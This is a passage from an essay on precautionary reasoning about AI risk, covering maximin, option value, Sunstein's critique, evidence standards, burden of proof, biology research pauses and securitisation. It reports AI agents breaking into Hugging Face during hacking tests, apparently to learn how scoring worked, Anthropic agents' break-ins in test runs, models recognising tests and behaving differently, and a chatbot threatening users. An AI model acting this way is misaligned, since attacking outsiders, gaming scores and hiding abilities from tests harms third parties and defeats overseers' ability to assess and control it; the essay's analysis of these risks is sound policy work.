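Advanced AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Estimates of the likelihoods are very unreliable, and permanent loss of human control would be unacceptable to almost everyone. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Gardiner thinks climate change meets it because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions, but Sunstein objects that following maximin on climate would mean much more expensive energy and more poverty. AI seems to fit the condition even less well, since supporters and critics alike expect the technology to be enormously valuable if it goes well. The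 economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, as holding whenever an outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it. On that reading the rule does apply to AI, but only for people who would not accept a small chance of catastrophe in exchange for any benefit, however large.

Maximin also supports precaution less than it seems to. Because it ignores probabilities, it attaches no value to making a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. In the invented example, the worst outcome without the measure is a loss of $10 trillion. With the measure, the catastrophe could still happen, and the loss would then be $10.01 trillion. Under maximin, doing nothing is therefore the better choice. Most real AI controls, including tests, monitoring and limits on access, only lower the odds of a catastrophe, so maximin supports them only if they also limit how bad the worst outcome can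 be.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts this result in a similar case, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A lake is dying, and adding iron might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail. The iron would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. Maximin recommends leaving the lake alone, because the worst possibility is that the lake dies and the animals are harmed too. Hansson considers this the precautionary choice. Minimax regret, another cautious rule that does not use probabilities, recommends adding the iron. It compares each result with the best that could have been achieved in the same circumstances, and favors the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Losing a lake that iron would have saved is a bigger shortfall than adding iron needlessly.

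*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons to focus on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, the view that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The difference affects how long a precaution should last. Someone moved only by ambiguity aversion should relax the precaution once research has established a precise, low probability, while someone moved by risk avoidance may want to keep it.

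*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner has found the core of precaution. It claims that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his rule does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. Sunstein is more sympathetic to the rule, within limits. In *Maximin* (2020), he argued that regulators would generally reduce well-being by following it. One reason, which he develops in the 2024 essay, is that a society facing dozens of possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for serious harms that are 90% likely. Yet he ends that essay by endorsing strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

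### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, found a reason for caution that does not require any special fear of bad outcomes. Their models concern irreversible projects, such as building on wild land. If people may later learn how valuable the land is, leaving it alone for now has an extra benefit, because they can still choose either way once they know. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines this option value as

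E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning the facts, and the second is what they can expect if they have to choose now. The difference is never negative, because people who learn something useless can simply make the choice they would have made anyway.

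The OECD illustrates this with a forest that farmers could clear. If they wait and its ecological value turns out to be high, keeping the forest yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If they wait and the value turns out to be low, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. Waiting therefore lets them choose the better option in either case. Farmers who clear the forest at once cannot reverse that choice if its value turns out to be high.

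Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied the idea to a planned motorway around Paris that would have destroyed public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to accept less at one time in return for more at another, though it holds more widely than economists had recognised.

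The same reasoning can support a temporary restriction on AI, as a longer version of the invented example shows. In this version, the cost and the harm are spread evenly over ten years, and the 1% is the chance that the danger is real. If it is real, it causes $1 trillion of harm a year. The measure costs $1 billion a year and prevents a fifth of the harm, or $200 billion a year. One year of study, at no cost, settles whether the danger is real.

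| Policy | Net gain in year 1 | Net gain in years 2 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent measure | $1 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion |
| Wait a year, then act only if needed | $0 | $17.91 billion | $17.91 billion |
| Provisional measure, reviewed after a year | $1 billion | $17.91 billion | $18.91 billion |

While nobody knows whether the danger is real, the measure prevents $2 billion of expected harm a year and costs $1 billion a year. Once the study is finished, the government pays for the measure only if the danger is real. In that case, it gains $199 billion a year for nine years, or $1,791 billion in total. The danger has a 1% chance of being real, so the expected gain is $17.91 billion.

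The provisional measure is worth $8.91 billion more than the permanent one, all because there is a 99% chance that the alarm is false and the government can stop paying $1 billion a year for nine years. The provisional measure beats waiting by $1 billion, the net gain from protection during the year of study. If the probability were 0.4%, below the break-even point, the measure would lose money in the first year and waiting would be slightly better.

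The result depends above all on the assumption that study will settle the question. If the study settled nothing, the provisional measure would continue and be worth $10 billion, the same as the permanent one. If the study had an even chance of settling the question, the provisional measure would be worth about $14.5 billion. According to the OECD's chapter, delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance. A year of research might well settle whether a model can break into a bank, but is much less likely to settle whether a future AI system will try to deceive the people who run it.

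The provisional measure also has to end if the study finds no danger. Waiting would be the better policy if there were more than about an 11% chance that officials would keep the measure anyway, assuming that a government that had waited would reliably act if the study did find danger. The example assumes that the harm is spread evenly over time. If it all came in the first year, waiting would prevent none of it.

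Finally, the restriction must not stop the study, as a permanent ban on training might. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, in which people come to understand a technology over time, from learning by doing, in which they discover its effects by expanding it. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, while expanding it risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can later scale back.

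Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a company may expand the technology in each period and is revised by the regulator as information arrives. They prove that such a limit gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Their model assumes that the technology is either good or bad, and that the regulator knows how society would value each case. Even so, the general idea seems right for AI, because a company cannot undo its expansion, but if it expands slowly it can still stop when bad news arrives.

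### Sunstein's objection

In 2003 many supporters of precaution used language much stronger than the five premises. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that a principle requiring regulators to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some such risk. Regulation can take away a useful product or push people towards a more dangerous substitute, and doing nothing leaves the original danger in place. The principle therefore forbids every option, including the precautions its supporters want. Applied to medical AI, it would forbid a system that sometimes misses a tumour, but would also forbid banning that system if doctors miss tumours more often.

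In Sunstein's view, so many people wrongly think the principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than forgone gains, trust nature more than new technology, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind. They also concentrate on how bad an outcome would be, neglect how likely it is, and overlook the wider effects of regulation. These habits could distort AI policy too. Films often show machines taking over but rarely show patients dying because a treatment arrived ten years late, so a takeover may come to mind more easily.

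Defenders reply that Sunstein attacked a principle few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the dangers of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to serious threats, and historical cases such as asbestos suggest that the dangers are often far from equal. Steel's requirement that a precautionary principle not forbid the precautions it calls for deals with the logical problem.

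This reply succeeds for the five-premise argument, as long as the premise that a measure reduces the risk refers to the total risk, including any the measure creates. The extra 0.2 percentage points in the invented example illustrate Sunstein's objection. They reversed the decision but did not make it impossible. His criticism is a good reason to look for such side effects before acting, but it does not prove that they always cancel the benefits.

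Sunstein also argued that weaker versions of the principle are trivial, because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. The long delays in acting on asbestos are evidence against that claim. He proposed the Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI, concludes that this principle would justify intervention without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. That may be so, but intervention could mean anything from a reporting rule to a ban, and Sunstein's earlier objection applies to the choice among these measures.

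### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

Expected value is an awkward guide when the possible harm is vast, because even a tiny probability can then justify acting. If the catastrophe in the invented example did a thousand times as much harm, the break-even probability would fall from 0.5% to one in 200,000. Some people count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm of extinction, which multiplies it by a thousand many times over. Almost any probability above zero would then justify almost any expense, and whoever described the largest disaster would win the argument. This reasoning has the same structure as Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager, in which even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

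Most defenders of precaution respond by excluding far-fetched threats, as Gardiner does when he requires realistic outcomes. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that all scholars working on the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. They have more trouble saying what makes a threat realistic. David Resnik, another philosopher, asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, based for example on precedent, coherence with other knowledge or how much a hypothesis explains. On this view, a threat can be plausible even if it is almost certain never to happen. But a threshold makes small differences in plausibility matter too much, because a threat just above it may justify enormous expense while one just below it is ignored.

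Side effects are a further reason to distrust these calculations. At a probability of one in 200,000, a measure that removes a fifth of the risk lowers it by one in a million. If the measure raised the chance of some equally vast harm by more than that, it would make things worse. Nobody could rule this out, because anyone who can imagine an unlikely way for AI to destroy humanity can also imagine one for the restriction to do so. For instance, a ban might prevent the discovery that would have stopped a later plague. When the probabilities are this small, people usually do not know whether a measure reduces the total risk. The argument assumes that it does, so it fails even if the threat is real.

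Most people who argue for AI precautions do not think the probability of catastrophe is tiny, so it is unfair to dismiss their case as Pascal's wager, as critics sometimes do. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a probability of 75% in a worked example where companies go at full speed from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats top human experts at nearly everything. That number is a judgement and could be far too high. But the right way to dispute it is to examine the evidence for it, since even a risk of a few per cent would be well within the range that people ordinarily insure against.

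### When two fears recommend opposite precautions

All five premises can hold both for the danger from AI itself and for the danger from a rival's lead in AI. A government may believe that an AI system beyond human control would cause a permanent catastrophe, and that slowing AI development would make this less likely. It may also believe that a hostile state with a decisive lead would cause a permanent catastrophe, and that speeding up development would make that less likely. Each precaution increases the danger that the other is meant to reduce.

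The United States and its allies began the Manhattan Project largely because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learnt that the Germans had given up their attempt, and he left the project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939 but unfounded by 1944, and by then the project no longer depended on it.

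Maximin is not much help in choosing between racing and pausing AI development. Gardiner's conditions for using it require an option that guarantees an acceptable minimum, and neither option does if racing could end in loss of control and pausing could end in domination by a hostile power. Expected value can give an answer, but only if we can estimate how much a given slowdown would change each risk.

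The two fears also depend on each other. A rival's lead is dangerous mainly if the rival can control what it builds. If nobody can control such a system, the state that builds it first gains nothing and may harm everyone. So the case for speed is stronger the easier control turns out to be. A country might still want to lead because it expects to be more careful than its rival, but then it has to be willing to give up some of its lead to take that care.

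Gan asks how much of a lead that would take. He combines two promises that the AI Futures Project's proposals imply. The first caps the risk of existential catastrophe, at 1% per company per month in the group's example. The second is a deadline, because the group estimates a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped. The development he models takes 18 months at full speed, so with a year's delay the leader has 30 months.

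In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows if nobody had done any safety research. Reaching the ceiling requires halving the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the minimum is 17.2 months. That fits within 30 months, but if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

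The policy he studies most closely is to do the safety research first and then develop the models on the usual schedule, but with a later start. Because computing power keeps growing, the company needs a smaller share of it for development after the delay and can continue its safety work with the rest. One version of this policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to keep both promises. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

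Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so his results are only as good as those judgements. The 1% monthly risk ceiling is also less strict than it sounds, since a company that stayed at it for all 30 months would have about a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. The model also treats the rival as a fixed date, but a real rival might speed up when the leader slowed down, or might be glad to slow down too.

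Both fears would ease if both sides slowed down together and each could check on the other. Limits on computing power would be fairly easy to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. A ceiling on risk would be much harder to check, because outside assessors would have to measure the danger itself, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

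## How much evidence a precaution needs

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to redesign or restrict while it is new, but people cannot yet tell which changes would help. By the time the harm is apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Lawmakers in 1908, for example, could have changed almost anything about the motor car but could not have predicted smog. By the time the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, the city depended on driving.

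Genus and Stirling complain that people cite this dilemma far more often than they read Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. He advised societies to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply. He distrusted projects such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, with their long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Large AI data centres have all four features, although the models that run in them are much easier to change. Collingridge said less about who should make the corrections, and he never explained how to decide which people a technology affects or how they could gain real influence over it.

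The dilemma describes a tendency, and regulators have often escaped it. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that a new technology may cause harm in a familiar way. For example, a new engine still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand. Civil aviation and nuclear power became fairly safe even though nobody fully understood how accidents would unfold, because a small number of expert organisations ran them with several layers of protection. Regulators have struggled more when the harm came about in a new way, when it depended on how people chose to use a technology, or when one name covered many different things.

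Parson counts AI among the technologies whose name covers many different things, so its dangers vary too. Malicious code written by a model exploits the kinds of flaw that security engineers already look for, whereas nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control. Any single standard of evidence for "AI risk" would be too strict for some of these dangers or too lax for others.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a similar difficulty, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that technologies would become entrenched,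 but rules can become entrenched too. An agency hires people to enforce them, and companies that have paid to comply may welcome a rule that keeps out new competitors.

Collingridge also assumed that knowledge would come with time. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that tests before release could therefore miss dangerous abilities. If that continues, some evidence will become harder to obtain as systems become more powerful, and waiting will be less informative than it was with cars.

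### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass-casualty disasters. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, asking for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats these statements as part of a broad movement that also includes many academics.

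Seventeen of those academics, led by Rishi Bommasani, had published a web article in 2024 asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. A larger group developed the position in the journal *Science*. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help generate evidence. When experts disagree, they think governments should speed up efforts to learn more. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, governments should also help researchers form a scientific consensus, including on what remains uncertain. The position has clear merit because a costly rule aimed at the wrong danger may be hard to repeal and does nothing about the right one.

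Casper and colleagues, who were criticising the earlier web article before the *Science* article appeared, argue that demanding evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and the companies that regulation would restrict pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the web article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Such ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

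The historical comparisons are with tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later regretted his part in such campaigns and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

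The comparisons show that an industry can stall by making a reasonable-sounding demand for evidence, but they are less useful for judging how much evidence is enough. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that existed. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Casper and colleagues also picked dangers that turned out to be real, and a company resisting a groundless scare would have said much the same thing. To learn how far to trust such statements, we would also need to count the false alarms.

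In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers can estimate probabilities from a record of similar events, and poker players can do so from an exact model of the game, but forecasters of AI risk have neither. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which includes preparedness and steps that make harm less likely when a shock comes.

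They oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on publishing model weights. They argue that if everyone relies on a few companies' models, a single flaw or theft affects everyone, and only those companies' staff have the access that safety research requires. They also object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

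Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast depends on a comparison between AI and earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI would not be a continuation of those technologies just because its effects arrive gradually at first. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they could be wrong. They admit that making AI widely available could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

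### Rules that produce evidence

These groups disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules can reduce ignorance.

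"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen goals for regulation that would help produce evidence about AI risks, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, documented shutdown procedures and incident reporting. It also compares the rules of six countries and the European Union, as of February 2025, against the list. None of the seven fully required independent assessments, and the United Kingdom met only one goal, by having a government institute for AI.

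Narayanan and Kapoor want many of the same policies, including transparency requirements, reports of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. They call some of these "evidence-seeking policies" and expect them to help however AI develops. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor are in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan is one of its senior advisers, so people on both sides of the dispute have worked on a shared account of the evidence.

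Narayanan and Kapoor think research is unlikely to resolve the differences in worldview behind the debate, while the Stanford institute hopes evidence will lead to consensus. Narayanan also co-wrote the *Science* article, so the two views are evidently compatible. Better data could show how often criminals use AI and for what, but it is much less likely to settle what a system far more capable than any today would do.

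Casper and colleagues defend registration rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power. They concede that computing power doesn't measure danger well, but argue that registering a harmless model only creates some unnecessary paperwork, a drawback they call practically negligible. They are probably right about registration. They also want fuller documentation, which could be expensive for a small developer. Because details of a company's security would be useful to thieves, they would show the public only redacted versions of these documents.

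A government might collect reports for years and never act on them. A rule that produces evidence would then become another way to delay. Lawmakers can guard against this by specifying in advance which finding would bring a stricter measure into force.

### From a mechanism to a measured harm

Much of the dispute treats evidence as something of which there is more or less. It also comes in kinds, which support different measures.

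| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | What it can usually justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A credible way for the harm to come about | Whether it happens in practice | Research, testing, registration |
| Laboratory test | A system can do something dangerous under test conditions | Whether real conditions are similar, and whether anyone would use the ability | Temporary limits on that system, tighter security |
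| Near miss | A harmful sequence began in real use and something stopped it | Whether the same thing would stop it again | Compulsory repairs wherever people run similar systems |
| Incident | The harm has happened at least once | How often it will happen and how bad it could get | Binding rules for the activity, liability |
| Measured harm | How often the harm happens and how much damage it does | Whether future systems will resemble past ones | Expensive and lasting restrictions |

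The last column is based on the principle that a measure needs better evidence the more it costs and the harder it is to reverse. Harms from which nobody would recover are an exception, because a government that waited for an incident would act too late.

A cheap precaution can also be justified with less evidence. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The evidence for the ban was little more than a mechanism, but manufacturers had substitutes, so a false alarm would have cost them little. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway write that the prediction of damage led people to check for it.

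Laboratory tests can mislead in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor suspected an infection, so tests overstated its ability to predict sepsis. But tests might understate the danger if a model recognises them and behaves differently, so we cannot assume that errors fall on the cautious side.

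People can read a near miss as a warning or a reassurance, and often both readings are partly right. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Parson, the public was exposed to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The accident showed that a reactor could melt and that the structure around it could hold. It was therefore a strong argument for retraining operators but a weaker one for closing every reactor.

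Even data on harms that have already occurred may be unreliable. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, so it contains what journalists found newsworthy. Still, some harms from AI are documented well enough that the debate about speculative risks hardly affects them. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

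### When finding nothing counts as evidence

"There is no evidence of harm" can mean that people searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that nobody searched. Only the thorough search is evidence that there is no harm, and its strength depends on how likely it was to succeed. If *p* is the probability of a danger before the search, and *m* is the chance that the search would miss a danger that is really there, then after an empty search the probability is

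(p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p).

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model can do something dangerous. If their test would miss the ability only one time in ten, a negative result lowers the probability to about 1%. If it would miss the ability eight times in ten, they learn almost nothing from a negative result, because the probability falls only to about 8%.

The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Casper and colleagues use it as an example of people neglecting warnings because of a good record. The shuttle fleet eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights, and at that rate a shuttle has about an 87% chance of completing nine flights safely. Nine safe flights were therefore nearly as likely with a serious danger as without one. Engineers had also found damaged seals after earlier launches, which was direct evidence of the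 danger.

The members of Congress who saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties from AI in 2024 were correct. But few people had looked, and the bill was largely about models that did not exist yet, so one would expect little evidence whether or not those models would be dangerous. Anthropic likewise had no evidence of its own models' break-ins until staff searched old test runs for them.

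A test that finds no danger is weakest as evidence of safety when the danger includes hiding from the test. Testers looking for hacking ability can give a model practice, better tools and many attempts, and if it still fails, they have some reason to think it lacks the ability. But a model with a tendency to deceive may behave well because it has recognised the test. This is one reason companies so often write that they "could not rule out" a danger. The phrase may mean that the result was worrying or only that the test was weak, and outsiders cannot tell which unless the company publishes how likely its test was to find the danger.

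### Who should bear the burden of proof

Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The two burdens can fall on different parties.

Developers should usually have to produce the evidence, because they have the systems and records and can run tests most cheaply. Without a legal duty to document dangers, they may also avoid writing them down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website that warns companies about engineers who report design flaws by email, because an opposing lawyer could later show the email to a jury. American courts have held written knowledge of a danger against a company, as in a 1981 case over a Ford car. If every developer had to document risks, and courts could compare companies' documents, keeping quiet would no longer be the safest course.

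The burden of persuasion is harder to assign. Narayanan and Kapoor would put it on whoever wants to restrict AI. Their principle about contested beliefs is a partly persuasive argument against a government licensing or banning models based on forecasts. But the belief that a risk is small enough to impose on everybody else is also contested, and the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume by default that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise, which means that those who want restrictions lose whenever the evidence is missing.

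American law has put the burden of proof on the company in some cases and on the government in others. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For most industrial chemicals, the government long had to show that a product posed an unreasonable risk. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the government's ban on asbestos, partly because officials had not properly considered less burdensome measures. A heavy enough burden of proof may therefore prevent regulators from banning even a product whose harm is as well established as that of asbestos.

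For AI, it seems reasonable to let the burden of persuasion depend on the action. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a model with known dangerous abilities should have to persuade others that doing so is safe enough, because publication is irreversible. A government that wants to stop a whole field of research should have to persuade the public that narrower measures would fail.

### Two pauses in biology

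In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Nobody had fallen ill, and the biologists had very little evidence beyond a mechanism by which the experiments could cause harm.

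About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume under containment that became stricter as the estimated danger rose, and that researchers should continue to avoid the most dangerous ones. The containment included using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

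Scientists then tested whether the feared danger was real. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. The restraint had slowed the field relatively little. Researchers produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it four years later.

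The second pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities. It covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Two teams had already made a deadly bird flu spread between ferrets, and in 2014 federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples. Those accidents were near misses, so officials had somewhat more evidence of danger than Berg's group did.

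The government commissioned a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages. The assessment could compare the dangers of different experiments, but there was little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so it could not estimate with confidence how likely a pandemic was. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began to review proposals for such experiments one by one before funding them. A presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in May 2025.

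A provisional measure is most useful when people can learn something while it is in force, as they could during the recombinant DNA pause. Researchers could test on mice whether altered bacteria spread cancer, and the pause ended because they had largely answered that question. During the second pause, researchers could not run an experiment to find out how often a laboratory accident would start a pandemic, and the pause ended when officials had agreed on a procedure.

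Parson, writing during the second pause, warns that the absence of disaster after Asilomar could reflect good management or good luck. Luck is now hard to believe as the explanation for recombinant DNA, because scientists all over the world have done such experiments for half a century and a common danger would have appeared by now. Few laboratories do the riskiest work on viruses, so years without a disaster are much weaker evidence that this work is safe. Scientists also still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident.

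Parson also explains that biologists could pause because public agencies funded much of their work and the researchers formed a small community whose members knew one another. Competing private companies fund most advanced AI development, so a government could not bring about a similar pause by withholding grants.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them for hacking ability. Researchers had long forecast this kind of harm. An independent investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

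The break-in shows that agents can attack an outside organisation without anyone telling them to. It also counts against two claims in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, but this harm arose during a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. They also expected that agents built to maximise a single score would, in open-ended real situations, be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous", but these agents were effective enough to break into a technology company. The essay's larger forecast, that AI will change the economy over decades, does not depend on either claim.

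The case for compulsory reporting also looks stronger. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. A reporting rule limited to released products would have missed a test like this one. The registration rule that Casper and colleagues propose covers advanced systems whether or not a company releases them.

The incident is much weaker evidence for a permanent loss of human control. The attack lasted about three days, and METR's explanation doesn't require the agents to have wanted power. Someone who expects a catastrophe would have predicted an event like this about as well as someone who expects a series of accidents that engineers learn to prevent, so the incident does little to decide between those views. It does count against the view that such escapes happen only in science fiction.

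We also can't infer from one break-in how common such events are. Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 test runs are a rate of one in 47,000, but other companies' tests and later models could have very different rates. The people who predicted escapes deserve credit, but their other forecasts need separate support, because anyone who issues enough warnings will sometimes be right.

Such an incident is enough reason to require companies to isolate their hacking tests properly, monitor them while they run, and report failures at once. These measures are a small burden compared with the damage a worse break-in could do. Justifying a halt to the development of more capable models would require a further premise, for instance that models' ability to escape will improve faster than engineers' ability to contain them. One failure of isolation cannot establish that, though it should lower our confidence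 in anyone who says containment is already solved.

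## How AI comes to be treated as a security matter

After the break-in at Hugging Face, a government could have sent safety inspectors or intelligence officers to OpenAI, or sent no one. The facts supported more than one response, and which one seems natural depends partly on whether people already think of AI as a security matter.

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security matter that warrants special measures. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the best-known theory of it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker tells an audience that something it values faces a threat to its existence, and that only an extraordinary measure can save it. A measure is extraordinary if it goes beyond the normal rules of politics, for instance through secrecy. If the audience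 agrees, the speaker has securitised the issue; otherwise, the speaker has only made a "securitising move".

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress, which it advises, set up a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. The commission treated the possibility that China would get there first as a threat to the country that justified this extraordinary measure. The recommendation alone was only a securitising move, because securitisation also requires the audience, in this case Congress, to accept the claim.

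In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that successful securitisation shows only that somebody has portrayed a danger persuasively, not that the danger is real. The theory therefore explains how a measure becomes legitimised, but not whether it is justified.

It is often unclear which audience must accept the warnings about AI. For California's SB 1047, the law settled whose consent mattered, but the legislature accepted the warnings behind the bill and the governor did not. Sometimes an agency starts to treat AI as part of its job without a major speech or vote, as when the US Department of Homeland Security involved its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) notes that researchers now study such routines as well as speeches.

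### Threats, risks and normal politics

Climate change fits the theory awkwardly. Many governments call it a grave danger, but they respond mostly with flood maps and building codes rather than emergency powers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, deals with such cases by distinguishing threats, which are direct causes of harm, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. An arsonist is a threat to a wooden house, and a missing smoke alarm is a risk. People defend against threats but manage risks with long-term precautions. Unlike Knight, Corry counts a condition as a risk even if nobody can estimate the probability of harm.

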